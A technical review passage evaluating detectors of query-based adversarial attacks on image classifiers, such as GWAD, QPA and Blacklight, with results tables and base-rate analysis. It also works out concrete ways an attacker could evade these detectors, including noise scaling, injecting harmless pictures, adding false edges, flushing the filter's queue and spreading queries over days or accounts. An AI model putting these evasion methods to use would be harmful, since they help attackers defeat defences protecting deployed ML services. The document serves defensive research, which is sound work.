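Without a defence, five of the six attacks succeeded on 95.7% to 99.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures within 5,000 queries, while Boundary Attack succeeded on 50.9%. The detection rates apply to windows that contain only queries from a single attack, which is the easiest case for GWAD.

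Naming the attack is much less reliable. Mistaking SimBA for another attack doesn't matter if the service responds to every attack the same way, because the detector still flags it. The mistake would matter to an investigator who wanted to know the attacker's method, or to a service that responds differently to different attacks.

Park and colleagues attribute the confusion to attacks that share peaks. SimBA and Sign-Flip, for instance, both have peaks at 0 and −1. But SimBA can also imitate NES. Suppose that neither adding nor subtracting the direction q₁ lowers the true class's probability, and the same is true of q₂. The attacker then sends

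x + q₁, x − q₁, x + q₂, x − q₂

This is the same order as in an NES estimate, and DS is always −0.707 because the directions are perpendicular and equally long. A SimBA attack that has stopped making progress is therefore indistinguishable from NES in update space. Runs that continue long after success may contain such stretches, but it is unclear how much of the misnaming they explain.

The 5.60% score on SimBA is especially striking because the dataset was the same as in training and only the target classifier had changed. The same network classified 98.22% of the CIFAR-10 validation histograms correctly. If the seven classes were equally common there, it must have done much better on SimBA, since a 5.60% score would have limited its overall accuracy to 86.5%. A new target can change the histogram even when the attack stays the same, because the classifier's answers determine which changes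 a SimBA attacker keeps, and so how often each DS value occurs.

### Transfer to other data and other attacks

The network trained on CIFAR-10 lost little accuracy on ImageNet, where it correctly classified 97.32% of validation histograms. A second network, trained on attacks against an ImageNet classifier, was 98.94% accurate on ImageNet but only 86.36% accurate on CIFAR-10. Both networks detected every attack in these tests, so the errors were again in identifying which attack was used.

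The width of the peaks may help explain the asymmetry. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's probing values fill only the two bins next to −0.5, while on CIFAR-10 they fill about six. A network trained only on the narrowest peaks may be less accurate on wider ones. The attacks' settings also differed between the datasets, with SimBA taking steps of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

GWAD also detected 100% of the queries from QEBA and SurFree, two attacks missing from its training data. QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump, is the easier of the two to detect. Even if QEBA drew its random vectors from a space of only 192 dimensions, a sixteenth of CIFAR-10's, its delta similarities would have a standard deviation of about 0.044, compared with 0.148 for harmless pictures.

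The SurFree result is stronger evidence of generalisation because SurFree doesn't estimate gradients. But two attacks are too few to show that GWAD will recognise every new attack, and this test did not include Square Attack.

### How many queries does GWAD need?

Park and colleagues chose a window of 256 values after testing shorter ones on 10,000 queries from HopSkipJump and Sign-Flip.

| Window size | HopSkipJump: detected | HopSkipJump: named correctly | Sign-Flip: detected | Sign-Flip: named correctly |
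|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0% | 91.7% | 99.4% | 85.1% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 90.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 95.8% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The longer window is mainly useful for identifying which attack is being used. Detection works almost as well with 16 values, which take only 18 queries to collect.

Harmless values might cluster by chance in a short window, and the ablation includes no false positive rates. For unrelated pictures, the risk should be small. About 18% of harmless CIFAR-10 values fall within three standard deviations of −0.5, using HopSkipJump's standard deviation. If the values were independent, the chance that all 16 did so would be about one in a trillion. Consecutive DS values are not fully independent because they share pictures, but a chance this small leaves a very wide margin.

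A short window can also help with attacks that GWAD otherwise misses. In the supplement to their 2026 evaluation, Ali and colleagues report that, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, GWAD flagged 42.36% of Square Attack's queries with a window of 16 values, compared with 8.7% with a window of 256.

### Comparison with Blacklight and PIHA

Park and colleagues also ran Blacklight and PIHA on 100,000 queries from each of five attacks on the MobileNet-V2 classifier for CIFAR-10. The table gives the hit rates.

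| Attack | In GWAD's training data | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Yes | 23.96% | 38.08% | 99.98% |
| HopSkipJump | Yes | 97.86% | 98.75% | 100.00% |
| NES | Yes | 99.96% | 94.66% | 100.00% |
| QEBA | No | 96.51% | 96.78% | 100.00% |
| SurFree | No | 98.77% | 70.96% | 100.00% |

Park and colleagues conclude that the older detectors largely fail against Boundary Attack. But Blacklight's hit rate of 23.96% is the share of queries it flags, so it could still detect more than a quarter of attacks. If it flagged each query independently with that probability, the chance of it missing 17 queries in a row would be 0.7604¹⁷, or just under 1%. A full run of 5,000 queries would produce about 1,200 flags.

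In practice, flags on different queries are not independent, because they depend on how far the attacker moves at each stage. Blacklight detected every Boundary Attack in Li and colleagues' tests, even though it flagged fewer than 70% of the queries on most datasets.

Which accuracy figure matters depends on how the service responds to a detection. If it bans an account after one detection, it needs to catch the attack early, and further flags add nothing. If it only refuses the flagged queries, the hit rate determines how much information still reaches the attacker. At a hit rate of 23.96%, Boundary Attack would still receive answers to about 3,800 of 5,000 queries. The attack could still fail, because Blacklight refuses the queries that most resemble earlier ones, which an attacker needs to close in on the original picture.

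GWAD's higher hit rate does not mean it detects attacks sooner. Blacklight can match an attack's second query with its first, whereas GWAD, starting with an empty 256-value window, cannot classify a full histogram until query 258.

If harmless traffic has already filled the window, GWAD may flag an attack sooner. After 64 HopSkipJump values, the two bins next to −0.5 would each hold about 20 attack values and 5 harmless ones, which is a clear spike. Park and colleagues measured the share of attack windows that GWAD flags, but not the number of queries before the first alarm.

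### False alarms

Park and colleagues tested all three detectors on several kinds of harmless traffic. For CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, they sent 10,000 pictures in random order. The other sequences were street scenes filmed from a moving car, night-time infrared pictures of animals and people taken from the air, and heads from Hollywood films, grouped by how similar the pictures were.

| Harmless traffic | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
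|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0.00% |
| Aerial infrared | 16.92% | Not applicable | 1.29% |
| Film heads, low similarity | 2.97% | 4.55% | 0.00% |
| Film heads, medium similarity | 0.71% | 2.25% | 0.00% |
| Film heads, high similarity | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

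PIHA cannot process the infrared pictures because it relies on hue, and they are grey.

GWAD had the highest hit rates and never had more false positives than the other two. A looser threshold alone therefore cannot explain its lead, at least on this traffic.

The very low rates are less certain than they appear. A rate of 0.03% on ImageNet means that 3 of 10,000 pictures set off an alarm. Successive windows share 255 of their 256 values, so all three alarms may have come from one unlucky stretch of pictures. The sequence contains only 39 windows that share no values, so it is a much smaller test than 10,000 separate trials.

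### Why consecutive frames are hard

When the pictures are unrelated, DS values scatter widely. In a smooth video, each frame is the previous one plus a small movement and some new sensor noise. A simple model shows what this does to delta similarity. Let every frame add the same movement v, of length a, and let each frame contain independent noise n of length b. Then

1. The updates are v + n₂ − n₁ and v + n₃ − n₂.
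2. In high dimensions, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to v. The dot product of the updates is therefore about a² − b².
3. Each update has a squared length of about a² + 2b².

Dividing gives

DS ≈ (a² − b²) / (a² + 2b²)

| Kind of video | DS | Attack with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Still scene, only noise (a = 0) | −0.5 | HopSkipJump, estimating a direction |
| Movement as strong as noise (a = b) | 0 | SimBA and Sign-Flip |
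| Movement much stronger than noise | Close to 1 | HopSkipJump, binary search |

Steady video can thus produce a narrow peak anywhere between −0.5 and 1, depending on how fast the scene moves, whereas GWAD's harmless training data contained only broad peaks. Real movement changes speed and direction, which widens the peak and may explain why GWAD flagged 18% of the film frames instead of nearly all of them. The street scenes caused no false alarms, probably because successive pictures differed more. Blacklight flagged only 2.17% of these pictures, so few can have been near copies.

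Adding real video to the training data would probably reduce the false alarms but not eliminate them. A still scene with independent noise has the same DS distribution as HopSkipJump's probing, so no classifier can separate the two from their DS histograms alone. GWAD would need other information, such as the model's outputs or the strength of the noise.

GWAD also depends on the order of the frames. If frames from one camera arrive mixed with other users' pictures, the peak disappears from its histogram. A detector with a shared store, such as Blacklight, still finds the matching frames.

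### What the rates mean for a million queries a day

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. If p is the share of events that belong to attacks, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

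p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins that each affected ten records, so p, the fraction of records affected by a break-in, was 0.00002. Even if a detector flagged all twenty affected records, only two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine at a false positive rate of 0.001%, and about 2% at a rate of 0.1%.

Query-based attacks leave a much larger trace. Suppose an image service receives a million queries a day, including two attacks of 5,000 queries each. One query in 100 then belongs to an attack. At its lowest hit rate in the main test, 99.42%, GWAD would flag 9,942 of the 10,000 attack queries. The number of false alarms depends on what the other 990,000 queries contain.

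| Harmless traffic | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of flagged queries that belong to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs, as in ImageNet | 0.03% | 297 | 97% |
| Aerial infrared pictures | 1.29% | 12,771 | 44% |
| Consecutive film frames | 17.99% | 178,101 | 5% |

The 97% figure for varied photographs is misleadingly high because it counts each attack thousands of times. Someone investigating the alarms would group the flagged queries into cases and find two attacks. If the 297 false alarms each came from a different user, only 2 of 299 cases, or 0.7%, would be genuine. If they came in runs of three, and each run was treated as one case, the share would be 2 of 101, or 2%.

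People soon stop trusting such an alarm. In the journal version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson cites research on power station and factory control rooms. The research suggests that most operators no longer trust a device once half of its alarms are false.

For at most half of its flagged cases to be false, the service in this example could have only two false alarms a day, a false positive rate of about 0.0002%. Park and colleagues' tests are far too small to show whether GWAD achieves this. When something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Zero alarms in 10,000 pictures are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.03%, or about 300 false alarms a day, even before allowing for the overlapping windows. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.0002% would take about 1.5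 million harmless queries without an alarm.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the service responds. Banning 297 legitimate customers a day would be unacceptable, even though refusing 297 legitimate queries out of a million would hardly trouble anyone.

The example also assumes that GWAD receives each attack's queries in an unbroken sequence. If it monitored all million queries as one stream, with the attack queries scattered at random, only about one triplet in a million would consist entirely of attack queries, so the histogram would contain almost none of the attack's angles. The service would have to keep a separate window for each account, or remove unrelated queries first, as GWAD+ does.

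## Can an attacker hide the pattern of updates?

An attacker can hide the pattern of updates from the basic version of GWAD by mixing enough harmless pictures into the attack. Enlarging the noise defeats Blacklight and PIHA but not GWAD. Park and colleagues tested both approaches, as well as attacks that change the noise distribution, and then added a filter to remove the harmless pictures.

### OARS and the size of the noise

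An OARS attacker uses refusals to learn how far apart queries must be to avoid a collision. Park and colleagues ran the original OARS code against all three detectors and measured these attack success rates.

| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OARS-NES | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| OARS-HSJA | 75% | 71% | 0% |
| OARS-QEBA | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| OARS-Square | 96% | 100% | 5% |

They also ran OARS-NES on CIFAR-10 with four fixed noise sizes. GWAD had a detection rate of 100% at every size, and the attack never succeeded against it. The table shows the results for the other two detectors.

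| Noise size | Attack success: Blacklight | Attack success: PIHA | Detection: Blacklight | Detection: PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 21.0% | 95.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.010 | 94.5% | 40.4% | 3.9% | 53.3% |
| 0.050 | 97.5% | 84.5% | 0.0% | 31.7% |

Park and colleagues call the noise sizes variances, but they must be standard deviations. A variance of 0.001 would mean a standard deviation of 0.032, and Blacklight stops recognising CIFAR-10 pictures at noise levels well below that.

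GWAD's results do not depend on the size of the noise, because multiplying all updates by the same factor leaves their delta similarity unchanged. If GWAD refuses every query, the OARS attacker, using the settings that Feng and colleagues published for CIFAR-10, tries ten noise sizes with 20 queries each and moves to a larger size every time. The search ends at its upper limit, a standard deviation of 0.5, with the angles between successive updates still the same. Drawing a replacement for a refused query doesn't help either, because the new noise vector is again independent and about equally long.

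Park and colleagues' test of GWAD is not fully adaptive, because OARS adjusts the size of the noise or of the steps, and GWAD was built to ignore size. Their use of the OARS configuration for Blacklight matters little, since Feng and colleagues use the same settings for every detector and change them only between datasets. Chen, Carlini and Wagner argued in 2019 that a complete evaluation requires attacks designed to bypass the particular defence. For GWAD, such an attack would use the refusals to tune something that changes the angles, such as the relative lengths of the noise vectors or the share of harmless pictures in the stream.

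The 5% for OARS-Square is also weak evidence about the ordinary Square Attack. OARS-Square changes several squares at once, while the ordinary attack changes only one. Ali and colleagues found in 2026 that GWAD detects the version with several squares better, and the ordinary attack succeeded far more often in their tests. This is probably because many squares with independent signs look more like random noise, which makes the angles more regular. Ali and colleagues also reran OARS, but only against two other detectors, so their work does not confirm the zeros in GWAD's column.

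### Noise vectors of unequal length

Delta similarity is constant only if the noise vectors are about equally long. The earlier formula for three consecutive vectors with lengths a, b and c gives these values for HopSkipJump's probing:

| a | b | c | DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.90 |

An attacker who changes the length of the noise from query to query can spread the peak at −0.5 across the range from −1 to 0. Park and colleagues tested a version of this attack that multiplies the noise by a factor α between 0 and an upper bound.

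| Upper bound of α | HopSkipJump: detected | NES: detected | Sign-Flip: detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.30% |
| 2.0 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.28% |
| 2.5 | 100.00% | 99.98% | 99.39% |
| 3.0 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.42% |

NES became gradually less effective as the bound rose, while detection hardly changed. But if α is drawn uniformly, the four rows repeat the same test of the angles, because the formula depends only on the ratios of the lengths, and doubling the upper bound doesn't change the distribution of those ratios.

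Park and colleagues do not state how often they drew a new α. If they drew one for each gradient estimate, it cancelled out within the estimate and hid almost none of the pattern. If they drew one for each query, the formula gives an average DS of −0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.29 for HopSkipJump's probing. This standard deviation is larger than the 0.148 for unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures, so in that case GWAD cannot have relied on a narrow peak. It may instead have detected the histogram's unusual shape. The values would stop abruptly at 0, with about a tenth of them between −0.05 and 0, whereas the harmless histograms in GWAD's training data came from bell curves.

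Varying the lengths less could be harder to detect. For small differences in length, the standard deviation of DS is about 0.61 times the relative spread of the lengths. A spread of 24% would give HopSkipJump's probing an average DS of −0.493 and a standard deviation of 0.148, almost the same as for unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures. The attacker would lose little accuracy, because it knows the lengths and can correct for them in its estimate. HopSkipJump's binary searches would still produce values of +1 and −1, but NES has no such searches, and an attacker can reorder its queries so that most of its values also lie near −0.5. This is a prediction from the formula, as Park and colleagues tested only factors that ranged all the way down to zero.

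### Noise with a shifting mean

The second way to change the noise is to shift its mean, which brightens or darkens the whole picture. Let m₁ be the change in the mean from the first query to the second, m₂ the change from the second to the third, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. For independent noise vectors,

DS ≈ (m₁m₂ − σ²) / √( (m₁² + 2σ²)(m₂² + 2σ²) )

Suppose σ is 0.1. If the attacker brightens the picture by 0.1 twice, DS is 0. If the attacker brightens it by 0.1 and then darkens it by the same amount, DS is −0.67. Without any change in brightness, DS would be −0.5.

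Park and colleagues limited the mean to a fraction of the image's own range of pixel values. GWAD detected every HopSkipJump and NES attack until that fraction reached 0.24, after which its detection rate began to fall. By then the attacks were already succeeding less often. At 0.30, HopSkipJump succeeded 61.54% of the time and NES only 10.2%, compared with 99.5% and 98.4% for the ordinary attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

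Shifting the mean of the noise spoils the attacker's gradient estimate. Random noise normally tests all directions with equal strength, but a shift adds the same amount to every pixel value, which changes the overall brightness. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a shift as large as the noise gives the brightness direction about 3,000 times the weight of any other. The attacker then learns very little except how brightness affects the classifier.

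### Inserting harmless pictures

An attacker can keep the noise unchanged and send unrelated pictures between the attack queries. Park and colleagues define the injection rate as the number of harmless queries divided by the number of attack queries. GWAD detected every attack up to an injection rate of 150%. Its detection rate fell to about 80% at an injection rate of 200% and to practically zero at 1,000%.

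The arrangement of the queries matters as much as their number. If the attacker spaces attack and harmless queries as evenly as possible, DS is close to −1 whenever a single harmless query comes between two attack queries.

| Injection rate | Repeating pattern | Share of DS values near −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A H | 50% |
| 150% | A H A H H | 20% |
| 200% | A H H | 0% |

At 150%, about 51 of the 256 values in GWAD's window would still fall into a single bin, forming a conspicuous spike. At 200%, perfectly even spacing leaves at most one attack query in any three consecutive queries, so the attack's noise no longer determines any of the angles and the attack should be hidden. GWAD still detected 80% at this rate, which suggests that the attack queries were arranged less favourably for the attacker, for example in batches.

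The test at 1,000% did use batches, with 100 harmless pictures for every ten attack queries. Ten consecutive attack queries contain eight triplets, so about 7% of the DS values, or 19 in a window of 256, still showed the attack's pattern. With so few, GWAD flagged at most 0.12% of the queries from any of the four attacks.

Park and colleagues argue that injecting harmless queries makes an attack require many more queries. They write that at the 200% injection rate, an attacker needs over 2.5 times as many queries to escape detection 20% of the time. By their own definition, that rate adds two harmless queries for every attack query, which triples the total. For Sign-OPT, they measured an average of 2,221 queries without injection and 7,095 at the 250% rate.

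The extra 4,874 queries would cost about $5 to $7 at the commercial prices Feng and colleagues quote, $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. Even at 1,000% injection, the whole attack would take about 24,400 queries and cost $24 to $37. Anyone with a serious reason to attack could therefore afford injection, though the service could still block it by limiting how many queries a user may send.

### GWAD+ and its edge filter

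Park and colleagues responded with GWAD+, which uses a filter called the Screener to remove unrelated pictures before computing delta similarity. The Screener handles each query in four steps.

1. Shrink the picture to 32 by 32 pixels and convert it to greyscale.
2. Find the edges with the Canny method, a standard technique for locating sharp changes in brightness. Each pixel becomes a 1 if it lies on an edge and a 0 otherwise.
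3. Store the resulting 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, in a queue of the last n queries. When the queue is full, the oldest entry drops out.
4. Compare the new edge image with those already in the queue. If it resembles any of them, pass the query on to GWAD. Otherwise, treat the query as harmless.

The comparison uses the XOR operation, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. With S(e) for the number of 1s in an edge image e, the score for the new image e₀ and a stored image eᵢ is

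S(e₀ ⊕ eᵢ) / ( S(e₀) + S(eᵢ) )

The score is 0 if the two images have identical edges and 1 if they have no edge pixels in common. Suppose each image has 100 edge pixels. If they share 90, 20 bits differ and the score is 20/200 = 0.1. If they share 10, the score is 180/200 = 0.9. Two images count as a match if their score is below a threshold that Park and colleagues set by experiment.

In a test with 100 HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10, the filter removed all the harmless pictures and passed on more than 99.5% of the attack queries, so GWAD again received an almost uninterrupted attack. The next table shows detection rates at 1,000% injection.

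| Attack | ImageNet: GWAD | ImageNet: GWAD+ | CIFAR-10: GWAD | CIFAR-10: GWAD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.00% | 99.83% | 0.12% | 99.24% |
| NES | 0.00% | 99.95% | 0.00% | 99.93% |
| Sign-OPT | 0.00% | 99.50% | 0.01% | 99.50% |
| Sign-Flip | 0.01% | 99.72% | 0.01% | 99.66% |

The length of the queue made little difference. Detection of HopSkipJump stayed between 98.86% and 99.61% whether the queue could hold 100, 200, 600 or 1,000 queries.

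The result for the shortest queue is odd. If exactly 100 harmless pictures separated the batches, they would have pushed every earlier attack query out of a queue of 100. The filter would then have found no match for the first query of each batch and missed a tenth of the attack. Either the batches varied in size, or the detection rate includes only the queries that reached GWAD.

### How an attacker might get past the filter

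The filter compares pictures with earlier pictures, so it is a form of input-space monitoring. GWAD+ flags a query only if the filter passes it on and GWAD then recognises the pattern, so an attacker needs to defeat only one of the two. This brings back the weakness that GWAD had avoided, because queries that differ enough from one another never reach the part of the detector that measures angles.

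OARS is the most obvious attack to try against GWAD+. Park and colleagues report that it failed against GWAD, but they don't report testing it against GWAD+. Enough noise to scramble the edges in an image would make the filter discard the attack queries as harmless, and the attacker could find the right noise level by seeing which queries are refused. The filter tolerates more noise than Blacklight's hash. In these experiments, GWAD+ still detected NES at a noise setting of 0.1, about ten times the level at which Blacklight fails. However, the OARS search on CIFAR-10 goes up to 0.5. On ImageNet, shrinking the image may average out much of the noise, so the attacker might need coarser noise patterns.

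Adding false edges could also work. If two queries share 100 real edge pixels and the attacker adds 100 others to each in different places, 200 of the 400 edge pixels fail to match and the score rises to 0.5. The attacker can make these additions as visible as necessary, because the perturbation budget applies only to the final adversarial example. But if they change the classifier's answers too much, they will spoil the attack, as query blinding did. Lee and colleagues demonstrated the general problem with Blacklight, whose fast comparison failed to recognise pictures that were still very similar.

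An attacker could also insert harmless pictures that the filter will keep. Park and colleagues inserted unrelated pictures, which are the easiest to remove. Frames from several videos would pass the filter because they match earlier frames of the same video, and they would dilute the histogram as before. Lee and colleagues anticipate a related tactic, in which an attacker floods a similarity detector with similar queries that are not part of any attack.

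An attacker can also push each attack query out of the queue before sending the next one. With a queue of 100, this takes 100 harmless pictures after each attack query. That would raise the cost of a Sign-OPT attack to more than $200, but an attack that needs only 40 queries would still cost about $4 to $6.

On a busy service, other customers would supply the harmless pictures, so the attacker would not have to send them. If a service receives a million queries a day and keeps one queue for everyone, 1,000 queries arrive in about 86 seconds. An attacker who sent one query every 90 seconds would usually find the queue cleared, and could complete 2,221 queries in 2.3 days. A separate queue for each account would prevent this, but Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

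### Two attacks at once

Interleaving several attacks takes fewer queries than inserting harmless pictures, because every query contributes to an adversarial example. If an attacker alternates between pictures x and y, each query resembles an earlier one, so the filter keeps them all. But each update goes from one picture to the other, so DS is always close to −1, whatever noise the attacker uses. If the attacker rotates among three pictures, the angles between successive updates depend almost entirely on how those pictures differ.

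Park and colleagues extended the filter to handle this case. The extended filter assigns each query to a channel by its similarity to earlier queries, and GWAD computes delta similarity separately within each channel. If the assignment is correct, the usual peaks reappear. In preliminary tests with two interleaved attacks, this version was more than 99% accurate.

The supplement gives no results for three or more attacks. It also does not cover target pictures that look alike, such as two photographs of the same road sign. If the filter put both into one channel, GWAD would again measure the jumps between pictures instead of the noise around each one.

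## What else in a sequence of queries can give an attack away?

Delta similarity compares consecutive updates, so unrelated pictures between an attacker's queries can break up the pattern. Other detectors use evidence that survives such interruptions. Query provenance analysis (QPA) adds up the similarities among many queries, and a 2026 detector tests how the model's answers change over time. Detectors for malware and text rely on other clues because their inputs cannot change by small amounts.

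### Adding up weak resemblances

OARS gets past Blacklight and PIHA by keeping each query just different enough from the most similar earlier one. *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a long series of such queries is itself suspicious. QPA stores the queries as a graph. Each query is a point, and a line connects it to the most similar earlier query. The line's weight is the share of hash codes the two queries have in common, usually calculated with PIHA's hash.

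An attack makes this graph grow in a pattern that Li, Zhang and colleagues call "spread and advance". The attacker first sends many noisy versions of one picture, which all connect to the original because it is their closest neighbour. If each noise vector has length L, a noisy version lies L away from the original but about √2·L from the other noisy versions. The attacker then steps to a new picture, which becomes the centre of the next cluster.

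The example below shows eight queries from an attacker who keeps them well apart. The weights are invented.

| Query | What the attacker sends | Most similar earlier query | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting picture | None | – | 0 |
| 2 | Query 1 with noise | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Query 1 with new noise | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Query 1 with new noise | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | A step to a new picture | 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
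| 6 | Query 5 with noise | 5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 7 | Query 5 with new noise | 5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 8 | Query 5 with new noise | 5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

At the threshold of 0.8 that Li, Zhang and colleagues gave it, PIHA would let all eight queries pass. QPA's anomaly score sums the weights in a connected graph, so it has already reached 3.4 and rises with every query. Two nearly identical holiday photographs might share 95% of their codes. PIHA would refuse the second, but their graph would score only 0.95 under QPA. If QPA averaged the weights instead, the photographs would score higher than the attack, whose weights average only 0.49.

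To keep harmless pictures out of the attack's graph, QPA first measures the similarities among about 1,000 harmless pictures. It then connects two queries only if their similarity exceeds the 90th percentile of those measurements. In a sample of ImageNet traffic, 84% of harmless queries had no connections.

### From an unusual score to an alarm

QPA looks for exceptionally high scores with Grubbs's test, a standard method for finding outliers:

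G = (largest score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose there are 20 graphs. Ten score 0, nine score 0.4, and the attack's graph scores 4. The mean is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.88, so G is 4.1. This is greater than 2.88, the critical value for 20 scores at the 1% significance level that QPA uses, so the attack's graph is an outlier. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) QPA removes the outlier and repeats the test until it finds no more.

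Simultaneous attacks can mask one another because their scores raise the standard deviation. If three of the 20 graphs scored 4, G would fall to 2.3 and the test would detect none of them. The effect disappears with hundreds of graphs. Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed four attacks into harmless traffic and detected 94% of the attack queries when the attacks had different target pictures, and 97% when they shared one.

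QPA then runs a graph neural network, which computes with points and their connections, on the suspicious graphs that contain more than 15 queries. Ordinary graph neural networks take numbers attached to points as input, but QPA's numbers are attached to lines. QPA therefore turns each line into a point and connects two of these points if the original lines shared a query.

This second stage prevents most false alarms. In tests with HopSkipJump, removing it raised the average false positive rate from zero to 5.29%. Removing the minimum similarity for a line raised the rate to 1.31%, and detection failed completely on ImageNet.

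### QPA's results

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ. For the ordinary attacks, there were 99 harmless queries for every attack query, nearly ten times the ratio that hid attacks from the basic version of GWAD. The last row shows separate tests with OARS.

| Average result | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 71% | 77% | 96% |
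| False positive rate | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries to detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| Attack success rate with OARS | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

PIHA's averages leave out the digit images, which have no colour. QPA's largest gains came against Boundary Attack and SurFree. On ImageNet, for example, QPA flagged 99% of SurFree's queries, compared with 5% for Blacklight and 6% for PIHA.

Blacklight's average false positive rate is misleading because it includes a rate of 13% in one test on digits. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight had fewer false positives than QPA in tests of four of the six attacks, and QPA's rate reached 0.18%.

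On the three colour datasets, all 36 success rates for OARS against Blacklight and PIHA are identical to those that Feng and colleagues published in 2023, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. The comparison is still informative because the attack code and default settings were the same.

OARS never succeeded against QPA on ImageNet. Its best results were on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 20% for Square Attack and 18% for QEBA. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes finish within ten queries. QPA cannot stop attacks that short, because it does not classify a graph until the graph contains more than 15 queries.

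The sum can stop an attacker who has learned how far apart to space queries, as one run of OARS with NES shows. About 97% of the queries escaped Blacklight and 99% escaped PIHA, and both attacks succeeded after roughly 3,000 queries. Against QPA, every query stayed below the threshold for a single pair, but the graph's score kept rising. After 614 queries, the attack could not find a direction in which to continue.

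Once QPA has flagged a graph, it refuses any query that connects to it, so OARS can no longer use refusals to find a safe spacing. A low success rate for OARS is therefore weaker evidence that QPA would stop an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could try to keep every similarity below the minimum for connecting two queries, which would leave the queries as isolated points. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger steps this requires would ruin the attack.

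QPA clears its graphs every 24 hours, so an attacker could also send a few queries a day and never build a large graph. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that such an attack would take 333 days, dividing an average of 6,721 queries per attack by 20 queries a day. But some very long attacks raise that average. SurFree needs only 167 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and QPA takes 45 to detect it, so an attacker who stayed just below 45 queries a day could finish in about four days.

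On frames from YouTube videos of faces, QPA had a false positive rate of 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA, the two pairwise detectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues partly credit QPA's feature extractor, which smooths out noise in individual pixels, but PIHA uses the same extractor, so this cannot explain QPA's advantage over it. The shape of the graph is a more likely reason, because each frame in a video of a moving face tends to resemble the one just before it, which produces chains instead of clusters around a centre.

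### Serial correlation in the model's answers

Lee and colleagues use the probabilities that the classifier computes for each query, which neither QPA nor GWAD uses. The service has these probabilities even if it shows users only a label. An attacker chooses later queries based on earlier answers, so the probabilities should drift or swing in a regular way. Lee and colleagues expect them to vary independently for harmless pictures that merely look alike.

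Their detector works in two phases. The first groups similar queries, using a modified version of Blacklight's method:

1. It quantises the pixel values into bins 80 levels wide, compared with Blacklight's 50, after adding a secret salt.
2. It moves some values up by one bin at random. The chance is higher for values near the top of a bin, but for CIFAR-10 it never exceeds 1 in 20. On average, this alters about one value in every two windows of 20.
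3. It takes a sample of windows and counts how many match earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 query joins a group if more than 33 of its 45 windows match. On ImageNet, more than 7 of 75 are enough.

The random rounding, called salted randomised quantisation, makes it harder for an attacker to plan changes that alter every window. The wide bins and the low threshold for ImageNet also bring more harmless pictures into the groups, and the second phase has to clear them.

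Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector takes the class predicted for the first query and lists its probability for every query in the group, p₁ to pₙ. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. With m for the mean, the correlation between values k places apart is

ρₖ = Σₜ (pₜ − m)(pₜ₋ₖ − m) / Σₜ (pₜ − m)²

and the test combines several such distances, or lags, into one number:

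Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k)

If the values are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each lag. The p-value is the probability of getting a Q at least this large by chance. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025.

Suppose the probability of the original class falls steadily over 15 queries, from 0.90 to 0.62 in steps of 0.02. The correlation at a lag of one, ρ₁, is 0.8, so Q = 15 × 17 × 0.64 / 14 = 11.7 and the p-value is about 0.0006, far below the threshold. If the values fluctuated and ρ₁ were only 0.2, Q would be 0.7 and the p-value 0.39. With 15 queries and one lag, a correlation stronger than about 0.53, positive or negative, sets off the alarm.

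Lee and colleagues chose the threshold using sequences of 15 queries from Square Attack and sequences of randomly chosen pictures.

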